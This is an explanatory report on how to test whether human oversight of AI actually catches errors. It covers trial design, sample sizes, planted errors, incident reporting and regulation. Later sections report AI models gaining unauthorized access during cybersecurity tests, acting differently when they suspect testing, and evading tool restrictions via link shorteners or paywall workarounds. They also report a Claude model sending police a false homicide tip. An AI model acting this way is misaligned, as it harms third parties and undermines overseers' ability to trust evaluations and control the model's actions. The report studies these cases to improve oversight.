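*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI. Researchers following it should state which version of the AI they used, whether earlier studies cited in support of the trial used the same one, and whether it changed during the trial. If it did, they should explain how and why.

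A companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before a trial begins. According to *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the plan should name the version of the AI and describe any changes since earlier studies.

Few researchers state which version of the AI they tested. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. The median trial met 90% of the full checklist, but only 20% of trials stated the version as required, the lowest figure for any of the 14 items specific to AI.

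Neither checklist requires researchers to keep the version fixed or to test the next one, so even full compliance would only document the problem. Both also leave out systems that keep learning from new data, because their developers knew of no tangible examples in healthcare in 2020. For language models, Zhang points to a newer checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, which includes the model's name, version and snapshot date among the items to report. Publishing the outputs that participants saw would help even more, because readers could then judge the errors for themselves.

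### What carries over to a new model?

A new model can change how often the AI is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how convincingly it writes. It may also act with more autonomy, so that the reviewer sees a finished action instead of advice. People might still respond the same way to a particular error, display or order of work. If they do, researchers can reuse the data on those responses from an old trial and measure only the new model's errors.

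For errors of several kinds, the calculation is:

missed errors = Σ *n*ₖ(1 − *c*ₖ)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of errors of kind *k*, *c*ₖ is the catch rate for that kind, and Σ means adding up over all kinds. The new model supplies *n*ₖ, and the old trial supplies *c*ₖ. In this invented example, reviewers check 10,000 outputs from each model. They always catch 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones:

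| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 300 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 260 of 400 (65%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Errors missed | 140 | 68 |

The overall catch rate falls by half, even though the reviewers respond to each kind of error exactly as before. A hospital that applied the old rate of 65% to the new model would expect its reviewers to miss 35 errors, but they would miss 68. The hospital is still safer with the new model, because fewer than half as many errors get through as before. A falling catch rate therefore does not prove that oversight has become less useful, and a published catch rate means little without a description of the errors it was measured on.

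The calculation works only if people respond to the same error in the same way when a different model makes it. Some of the evidence suggests that the direction of an effect can stay the same when the system changes. In 2021, doctors followed wrong advice written by human experts, and in 2025, wrong advice from ChatGPT also lowered doctors' scores. In many kinds of visual search, people have missed rare targets more often than common ones.

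The size of an effect is less likely to hold for a new model, because it also depends on how the model presents its answers. In the melanoma experiment, for example, wrong predictions did more harm when a language model explained them. If a new model writes more persuasively or arranges its answers differently, people may catch its errors at a different rate even if it makes the same ones.

Older results become harder to apply as models become more autonomous. The rate at which people catch errors in an AI's written advice gives little idea of how often they will stop an agent that has already acted, for example by sending an email. Researchers would need to measure that separately.

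### Are the errors of better models harder to catch?

Better models make fewer errors, and the search experiments suggest that people would miss a larger share of them simply because they are rarer. The remaining errors may also be more plausible, because developers can most easily fix the mistakes that people notice. A strong model may also fail mostly on cases that are hard for people too, where the reviewer would have made the same mistake. ChatGPT's later answer to the chest-pain question was an error of this kind, although it came from a changed model, not necessarily a better one.

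But weak models can make plausible errors too. An invented court case can look real until a lawyer looks it up. A newer tool that quotes its sources might make errors that are easier to check, even if they look no less convincing.

None of the trials described so far settles this, because none randomly assigned reviewers to an older or newer model and measured how many errors they caught. METR's fixed-task experiment compared two Claude models, but it measured how much people achieved, not how well they checked the AI. The code review experiment varied the code's complexity, but the harder code came from the researchers' choice of material, not from a better AI.

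A direct test would vary the source of the errors and their frequency separately. Some reviewers would see an older model's errors and others a newer model's, and within each group, errors would make up 20% of outputs for some reviewers and 2% for others. If plausibility matters, reviewers should miss a larger share of the newer model's errors at the same frequency. If rarity matters, they should miss a larger share at 2% than at 20%, whichever model made the errors. The test would take a lot of work, because at 2% a reviewer has to check 500 outputs to see ten errors.

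### Fixing the version or storing its outputs

The simplest remedy is to use one fixed version of the AI throughout the trial, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. This requires the provider's cooperation, because the provider can change the safety filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing the model itself. Paskov and colleagues therefore suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. Researchers can also run a model with published weights on their own computers, where nobody can retire it. Either way, the result still describes a model that most users may soon stop using.

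Researchers can avoid depending on the provider by saving the model's outputs and showing them to every participant, as in the first half of the chest-pain trial. They then know which outputs are wrong, and another team can repeat the experiment years after the model is no longer available. If a different group of physicians saw the April 2023 advice today and responded differently from the original group, the cause couldn't be a change in the AI. It could still be a difference between the two groups, so the new team would need to recruit similar physicians.

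However, participants can't question stored outputs. A physician can't ask ChatGPT to justify its advice, which could help catch an error. ChatGPT also can't talk the physician out of a justified doubt, as it might in real use. The method therefore suits oversight of finished reports or code changes better than oversight of long conversations. Researchers can replay a recording of an agent at work, but the agent can't respond to the viewer's objections.

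### Testing kinds of error instead of models

A trial may stay useful for longer if researchers deliberately include different kinds of errors, such as invented facts, omissions, faulty reasoning and wrong doses, and report a catch rate for each. When a new model arrives, they could test it without human participants, count its errors of each kind and apply the formula above, which is far quicker than running another trial.

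Estimating a separate catch rate for each kind of error makes each estimate less precise. With four equally common kinds, each catch rate rests on a quarter of the data, so its confidence interval is about twice as wide as the overall one. Researchers also have to agree on the categories, and two errors in the same category may not be equally hard to see. Most importantly, the old trial gives no catch rate for a kind of error that only the new model makes. If a tenth of the new model's errors fit none of the categories, the forecast should allow for reviewers missing anywhere from none to all of them.

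### Adding new versions to a running trial

Medical researchers sometimes run platform trials, which add new treatments and drop old ones without starting over. A hospital could do the same with AI versions by randomly assigning reviewers to the current version or the new one whenever an update arrives. As in the double wedge design, it should compare only results from the same period. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the old version's errors in the spring. By the fall, with more practice, they catch 66% of the old version's errors and 58% of the new version's. Comparing the new version's fall result with the old version's spring result makes its errors look only 2 percentage points harder to catch, but the difference within the fall is 8 points.

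This design works only while both versions are available. If the provider retires the first version before the third arrives, researchers have to compare those two indirectly, through the second, which adds uncertainty. Two comparisons with margins of error of 6 points each give a combined margin of about 8.5. The hospital also has to keep paying for the trial as long as it wants answers.

Companies could provide some of this evidence cheaply. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often release products in stages because they can't supply everyone at once. If practical limits decide who gets the new version first, researchers can compare early and late users. But the comparison is biased if a company gives its most eager customers early access. Drawing lots for the order would remove that bias at little extra cost.

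Another option is to repeat a small core trial at each release, with the same tasks, scoring and type of reviewer. This gives a current figure, but even a small trial needs many decisions. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% requires about 385 decisions on wrong outputs for each version. With ten wrong outputs per reviewer, that takes 39 reviewers per version if all decisions are independent, or about 73 if decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1.

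Each round should also show some reviewers the previous version's stored outputs. Otherwise, the trial would compare this year's reviewers with last year's, and that comparison would not be randomized. Researchers should also keep the tasks out of training data, because a model trained on them will make fewer errors in the trial than at work.

### Agreeing on changes with regulators in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can agree on future updates with the Food and Drug Administration through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and the risks. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. Patients can benefit from improvements sooner, but the plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, and a company whose product relies on someone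 else's language model may not know what the next version will do.

Such a plan also needs a rule for when old evidence no longer counts. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for AI dietary advice published in October 2026, proposes one. It accepts partial retesting only when a change is isolated and can't affect clinical decisions. Under the framework, a change of model requires repeating every affected stage of testing, and possibly all of them. A company given 60 days' notice of a model's retirement would have to finish that work within those 60 days.

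If the product's safety depends on a doctor checking it, the tests should include the doctor. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, the new model makes 75% fewer errors, but only 51% fewer get past the reviewers. Under a plan that tested only the model, the update would be approved based on the 75% reduction.

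## Can a trial show that oversight prevents rare or severe harm?

A test that includes the doctor can work well when doctors miss the AI's errors often enough to measure. But people also rely on oversight to prevent rare harms, such as a fatal dose or an agent wiping a hospital's records. A trial can measure oversight's effect on these harms only if enough of them occur while it runs.

### How many cases would a trial need?

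Suppose that 1 in 400 of an AI's outputs contains a dangerous error and that reviewers miss 40% of those errors, so 1 output in 1,000 leads to harm. A new way of reviewing might halve the misses, which would cut the harm to 1 in 2,000. Researchers planning a trial of it would usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. They would also want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which is called the trial's power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

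*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates and *p̄* is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.0005, the top of the fraction is about 0.0118 and the bottom is 0.00000025, so each group needs about 47,000 cases.

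| Harm rate now | Cases per group to detect a fall by half | Cases per group to detect a fall by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 22 million |

In every row, a trial must run until about 47 cases in the control group have ended in harm before it can detect a halving of the rate of harm. Cases that end without harm add very little information.

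Collecting 94,000 cases would take more than three years at the Los Angeles court, which handles up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year, and the AI would probably be obsolete by then. The Penda researchers similarly estimated that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Real trials need even more cases than the formula gives, because cases that the same person reviews are not independent.

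### What does a clean record show?

If a trial sees no harm in *n* independent cases, the true rate may still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no harm occurs in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons at a time when some were claiming that nobody had died in their series of operations. 3,000 cases without harm are therefore compatible with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without harm.

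A clean record shows even less about how well reviewers catch dangerous errors. In the example above, 3,000 outputs would contain only about eight such errors. If reviewers caught all eight, the company could truthfully advertise 3,000 cases without harm, but by the exact formula its reviewers could still be missing up to 31% of dangerous errors.

The limit is not an estimate of the rate. It can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. The rule is also little help when some harm would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected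 about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Hospitals have the same difficulty with AI, because some patients die whether or not the AI made a mistake.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Suppose a company wants its reviewers to skim AI outputs instead of reading them in full. It tries each method on 5,000 outputs. Five harmful errors get through with full reading and ten with skimming. The *p*-value is about 0.2, so the company reports no significant difference and switches to skimming. But the data are compatible with anything from a one-third fall in harmful errors to a nearly sixfold rise. If skimming doubled the rate of harmful errors from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial of this size would fail to detect the increase about three times in four.

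*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a trial with fewer participants is more likely to find no significant difference. A company that wants that result can therefore get it by running a worse trial. Researchers with no such motive also often take the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments are equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference had found nothing significant.

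A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the new method. Before the trial begins, researchers set a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept in return for the method's advantages. As Axelsson explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025), the method passes only if the less favorable end of the confidence interval lies within the margin. The method will therefore usually fail if the trial is imprecise.

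*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports a Swedish trial of this kind, MASAI. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and also helped them find cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

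*AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) describes a trial of 105,915 women in which the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's margin allowed an increase of up to 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, so the AI system passed narrowly because the top of the interval was 1.18.

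The system passed only because the AI group did better, with about 82 cancers compared with about 93 in the group without AI. If the two groups had had identical rates, the interval would have reached about 1.34 and the system would have failed, even with more than 100,000 women in the trial. MASAI also tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much the radiologists' checking contributed.

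Axelsson warns that methods look alike when reviewers don't follow them properly. If busy reviewers skim when they should be reading in full, skimming will look no worse than full reading. Small losses can also add up when each new method only has to roughly match the previous one. If three changes in a row pass and each raises harm by 20%, harm rises by 73% in total. This is a particular danger with AI because a company may change its model several times in two years and compare each version only with the one before it.

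### Does the trial measure the right harm?

When severe harm is too rare to study, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which is a more common event that they expect to change along with it. Interval cancers, for example, are partly a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Hickey and colleagues also mention composite outcomes, which combine several kinds of event to raise the count. Treatment failure in the later Penda trial was a composite outcome.

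The overall catch rate is also a surrogate if the aim is to prevent disasters. In this invented example, a new screen layout makes small errors easier to see but moves the dosage table out of view:

| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors caught, out of 990 | 594 (60%) | 693 (70%) |
| Severe errors caught, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| All errors caught, out of 1,000 | 602 (60.2%) | 698 (69.8%) |

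The overall catch rate rises by almost ten points, but reviewers miss five severe errors instead of two. With only ten severe errors per group, the increase in missed severe errors could easily be due to chance, so the trial's only clear result would be the reassuring rise in the overall catch rate.

A surrogate is more trustworthy if earlier trials have measured both it and the outcome it stands for, and found that the two change together. At Penda, better records did not come with a clear benefit to patients.

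### When many users share one error

The formulas above assume that cases are independent, but thousands of hospitals may use the same model, and a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a bad update makes 10% of outputs harmful for that month, and that no harm occurs otherwise. On average, 1 output in 1,000 is harmful. A trial that collects 3,000 cases in a single month has a 99% chance of seeing no harm. If harmful outputs occurred independently at the same average rate, the chance would be 5%.

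The 3/*n* rule fails here because the trial sampled one month, not 3,000 separate risks. Lowering the upper limit on the monthly risk to 1% would take about 300 months without a bad update.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents with a shared cause. Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Counting these as four independent failures would be a mistake, because correcting the configuration might have prevented them all.

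### What if the system behaves differently in a test?

A trial measures the average effect of oversight on the errors the system makes during the trial. If the system behaves differently in ordinary use, the trial tests reviewers on the wrong errors. Randomization doesn't help, because both groups see the test behavior. More cases don't help either. If a system never takes some harmful action in tests but takes it in 1 of every 500 real tasks, a trial with a million test cases will record no instances of it, and the 3/*n* rule will put the rate below 3 in a million.

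This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model's output depends on its input and test cases may be shorter or tidier than real ones. Upstox, an Indian brokerage, reported that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant with safety expectations when it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it masked important problems.

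Models can also behave worse in a test than in ordinary work. In the four incidents above, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, so the models may have done things they would have avoided on a system they thought was real. Researchers can reduce this difference by using tasks recorded from ordinary work or by running the trial inside that work, but they can't be sure they have eliminated it.

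### Planting errors in live work

Researchers don't always have to wait for harm to happen, because they can break its rate into two parts:

harm rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of them that reviewers miss

In the example at the start, this is 1/400 × 40% = 1/1,000. Researchers can measure the second part by supplying the errors themselves.

Airports test screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and then tells the screener that it was a test. This measures how often screeners catch the fake threats during a normal shift, with the usual fatigue and interruptions. The mammogram experiment by Evans and colleagues used the same idea.

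Planting dangerous errors among the outputs makes a trial far smaller. By Hickey and colleagues' formula, detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 20% takes about 82 dangerous errors per group. The 47,000 ordinary outputs would contain about 118, so reviewers in a trial without planting would spend nearly all their time reading outputs without a dangerous error. A trial with planted errors still needs some of these outputs, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If planted errors make up 1% of the work, each group needs 8,200 outputs.

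However, planted errors cover only the kinds of error that someone thought of. They may also keep reviewers more alert, since reviewers know that a test could come at any moment and get feedback when it does. That may be a good reason to plant errors permanently, but the measured catch rate then won't apply to an organization that doesn't plant them. Proving that reviewers almost never fail also takes many planted errors. Even if reviewers catch all 300 planted errors in a trial, their true miss rate could still be 1%.

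A projected image also tests only the person at the screen. Covert testers carry physical objects, so they test the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A company could similarly test whether its full review process, instead of just one reviewer, stops a dangerous code change.

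### Rehearsing failures in a simulator

Pilots and nuclear plant operators practice emergencies in simulators that reproduce the cockpit or control room. An AI company could build a copy of its own systems in which an agent starts deleting backups, and see whether the engineer on duty stops it. This would measure how quickly and how well people respond to a failure they might never encounter at work, without risking any real backups.

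Simulator sessions are expensive, so they usually include few participants. If 20 engineers all stop the agent, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. Participants also expect something to go wrong, so a simulator is better at showing whether people can handle a failure than whether they would notice one during routine work after months without trouble.

### Calculating the risk of human error

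Nuclear engineers also plan for accidents too rare to study by waiting for them to happen. In human reliability analysis, they divide a task into steps, estimate the probability of human error at each step, and adjust that probability for conditions such as time pressure or a confusing display. They then combine these probabilities into an overall probability that the person fails at the task, which they use in a model of the whole plant.

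THERP, a method that Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is especially relevant to oversight because it covers a second person who checks the first. Suppose each would miss an error 1% of the time when working alone. The chance that both miss it depends on how much the second person's work depends on the first's:

| Dependence | Chance that the second misses it if the first did | Result for *p* = 1% | Chance that both miss it |
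|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Adding a second reviewer may make a company's process only twice as safe if that reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the output, or reads the same AI summary as the colleague. The company might assume that the process is a hundred times safer.

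The calculation relies on uncertain inputs. Analysts have to judge how dependent the two people are, and changing that rating from "none" to "high" changes the result fiftyfold. The probabilities in older methods also come largely from expert judgment and from tasks such as reading gauges and operating valves, which are poor guides to how often an engineer overlooks a flaw in AI-written code. Trials with planted errors could provide better estimates of these probabilities.

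### Finding harm after it has happened

Planting, simulation and reliability analysis all require someone to imagine the failure in advance. Incident reporting starts with failures that have already occurred, so it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) is an example. It covers what Claude models did in the company's own tests and work, not for customers. Claude sometimes exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also sometimes submitted sensitive forms on real websites or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

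One of the forms was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

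The model sent the false tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). (Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's own report gives October 8.) Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable, but they hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them. A system that relied on victims to report incidents would have missed this one.

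Incident reports can't show how common a failure is, because they count only the failures that someone noticed. Calculating a rate would also require the number that nobody noticed and the number of tasks in which the failure could have occurred. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance for drugs advises against calculating the frequency of side effects from voluntary reports. Incident reports also have no control group. If a company introduces closer monitoring and its reported incidents double, the monitoring may be finding a larger share of incidents while the true number falls.

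Searching records systematically is better than waiting for reports, but it can still miss incidents. Before its September account of the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the incidents, because the scan overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

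Searching a huge number of transcripts doesn't show how well the search recognizes an incident. It found all four incidents that were already known, but by the exact formula, a search that misses up to 53% of incidents could also have found all four, and their shared cause makes this even weaker evidence. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by planting realistic invented incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all of 300 varied ones, it would probably be missing fewer than 1% of incidents of those kinds.

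The same test would suit the company's new safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report, but their builders presumably knew those cases. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its measures reliably catch such behavior. Blocking incidents the builders had never seen would be much stronger evidence that the measures are reliable.

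## Should claims that oversight makes AI safe require evidence from trials?

Companies and public agencies often defend an AI system by pointing out that a person oversees it, and several laws also rely on human oversight. Yet overseers in the hiring and lending experiment didn't stop the AI from discriminating, and many doctors in the medical trials followed wrong advice from the AI. People disagree about how much evidence a company or agency should have to produce before anyone relies on its claim that oversight makes an AI system safe.

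### What does the law require now?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually the company that developed it) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

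The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention trials, although the word "effectively" could be read as calling for evidence. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard. In the wrong-advice trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points even though they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

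The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Even for these systems, the law does not require anyone to test how many false matches the two people catch.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The second group includes AI in medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public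 authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test whether their systems comply with its requirements, including those on oversight, but it doesn't require a trial with overseers. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems also carry out the conformity assessment, the formal check of compliance, without an outside body. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether the oversight works, and a company that assesses itself has a reason to prefer a checklist.

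A technical standard may narrow that choice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects of the standards it has requested. It explains that a harmonized standard can give a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law. The draft from DIN, Germany's standards organization, is titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". It was open for public comment until October 7, 2026. If the final standard keeps the clause, tests of overseers could become routine even though Article 14 doesn't mention them. But the heading could cover either a questionnaire or a randomized trial, so the kind of test required will depend largely on the final wording.

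Medical AI must also meet medical device rules. The EU requires a clinical evaluation of every device and, for implants and the highest-risk class, usually a clinical investigation in patients. The investigation doesn't have to be randomized or measure whether doctors catch the device's errors. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market after their makers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the devices are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. For some software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, FDA guidance recommends comparing doctors' performance with and without it. This is an assistance trial, so it doesn't measure how often doctors catch the software's mistakes.

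In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device rules if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't depend on whether doctors actually do so. In the EU, by contrast, the law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

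None of these rules requires a randomized trial of the overseer.

### The case for mandatory trials

In 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States, although a human operator was supposed to be supervising it. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine, the car's alert to take over came 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, which was long enough, according to the article, for the operator to become complacent and stop supervising.

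The article, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, objects that the Act assumes systems will be designed so that oversight works. It proposes requiring randomized trials in conformity assessments, to find out whether and how people can oversee each high-risk application. It adds that nobody should use a system in its current form if it has biases that overseers can't prevent.

The economist Walter (2023) similarly argued in *Human Oversight Done Right* that the Act should have people monitor AI only where they do so effectively. His proposals include empirical tests of oversight, though not necessarily randomized ones, according to *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, a summary by ZEW, the research institute where he works. He also wants overseers to get feedback on their past decisions so they can learn from them.

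There are good reasons to insist on trials. Whether oversight prevents errors is a question of cause and effect, and the usual substitutes for a trial have serious flaws. Overseers can't report the errors they missed, and the developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Companies that sell AI profit from claims about oversight, so it seems fair for them to pay for testing those claims. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment by its author in which people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A company that relied on practice and explanations to improve its oversight might therefore discover that the oversight was failing only after someone had been harmed.

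A mandate would still leave the company important choices, such as which errors to include in the trial. Suppose its reviewers catch 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If 90% of the errors in the trial are obvious, the company can report a catch rate of 74%. If half are obvious, the same reviewers catch 50%. A regulator would have to specify the mix of errors, or at least require a separate result for each kind.

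Requiring trials would also mean deciding what counts as passing. A trial can show that reviewers catch 60% of errors, but whether that is enough depends on how often the AI is wrong, how bad its errors are and what would happen without it. The provider's test reviewers may also be fresher or better trained than the customer's staff who will oversee the system. A trial before sale can show that effective oversight is possible, but each customer would still need to check that its own staff achieve it.

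### Putting the burden of proof on the agency

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted legislation, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial risk assessment tools. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect.

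His second, more serious objection is that an oversight rule can lead an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because the human reviewer appears to solve the problem. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. An oversight rule that doesn't work can therefore leave people worse off than having no rule.

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and doesn't violate fundamental rights, because no reviewer can make up for a failure on either point. It would also have to provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish this justification and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and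 approved it.

At present, a critic has to show that oversight fails, which is difficult without access to the agency's records. Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which couldn't adopt the algorithm without evidence that oversight works. The agency could use whatever kind of study suits the decision, so a small town wouldn't have to run its own trial of every tool.

But this flexibility is also a weakness, because an agency could cite a favorable study of different people and a different system, or choose a flattering measure. A county in Dane County's position could report that its judge agreed more often with the risk score, although the judge made no fewer detectable errors. Public approval doesn't necessarily solve this, since few people can tell a strong study from a weak one.

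Green's reading of the evidence also deserves some caution because it predates nearly all the trials with language models. The law students who reviewed debt cases in one of those trials, for instance, caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations. Results like these weaken the claim that oversight usually fails, but the results vary between trials, which strengthens the case for asking each agency for evidence about its own form of oversight.

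Evidence gathered before adoption can also go out of date as officials get used to the system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and monitoring over-reliance once a system is in use. In his research, AI that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. An agency that approved such a system after a one-day test might see the gain in speed but not the later decline in error detection.

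### Matching the evidence to the claim

"Oversight makes this system safe" can mean several things, and they don't all need the same evidence. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) develop this idea in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* for AI systems used to make claims about people. In their example, a hiring system accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer reads a prediction of a short stay as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence and rejects her. The system's accuracy supports the prediction but doesn't show that the system measures diligence or that the rejection is justified.

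They propose that an institution prepare a "validity case" for each claim it relies on. In it, the institution states the claim, gives the evidence and explains where the claim applies. It also sets out what it would have to do if the evidence falls short, which may include limiting how it uses the system, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering decisions it has already made.

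The validity cases that Mukundan and colleagues describe would also work well for human oversight, though they don't propose this use. A company would first have to say whether it is claiming that a person looks at each output, that the person catches most errors, or that the person prevents serious harm. It couldn't use evidence for the first claim to support the third. Their rule for benefits is that a benefit that depends on an inference should count only as far as the evidence supports that inference. Under the same rule, a regulator could give a company credit for oversight only as far as the company has shown that the oversight works.

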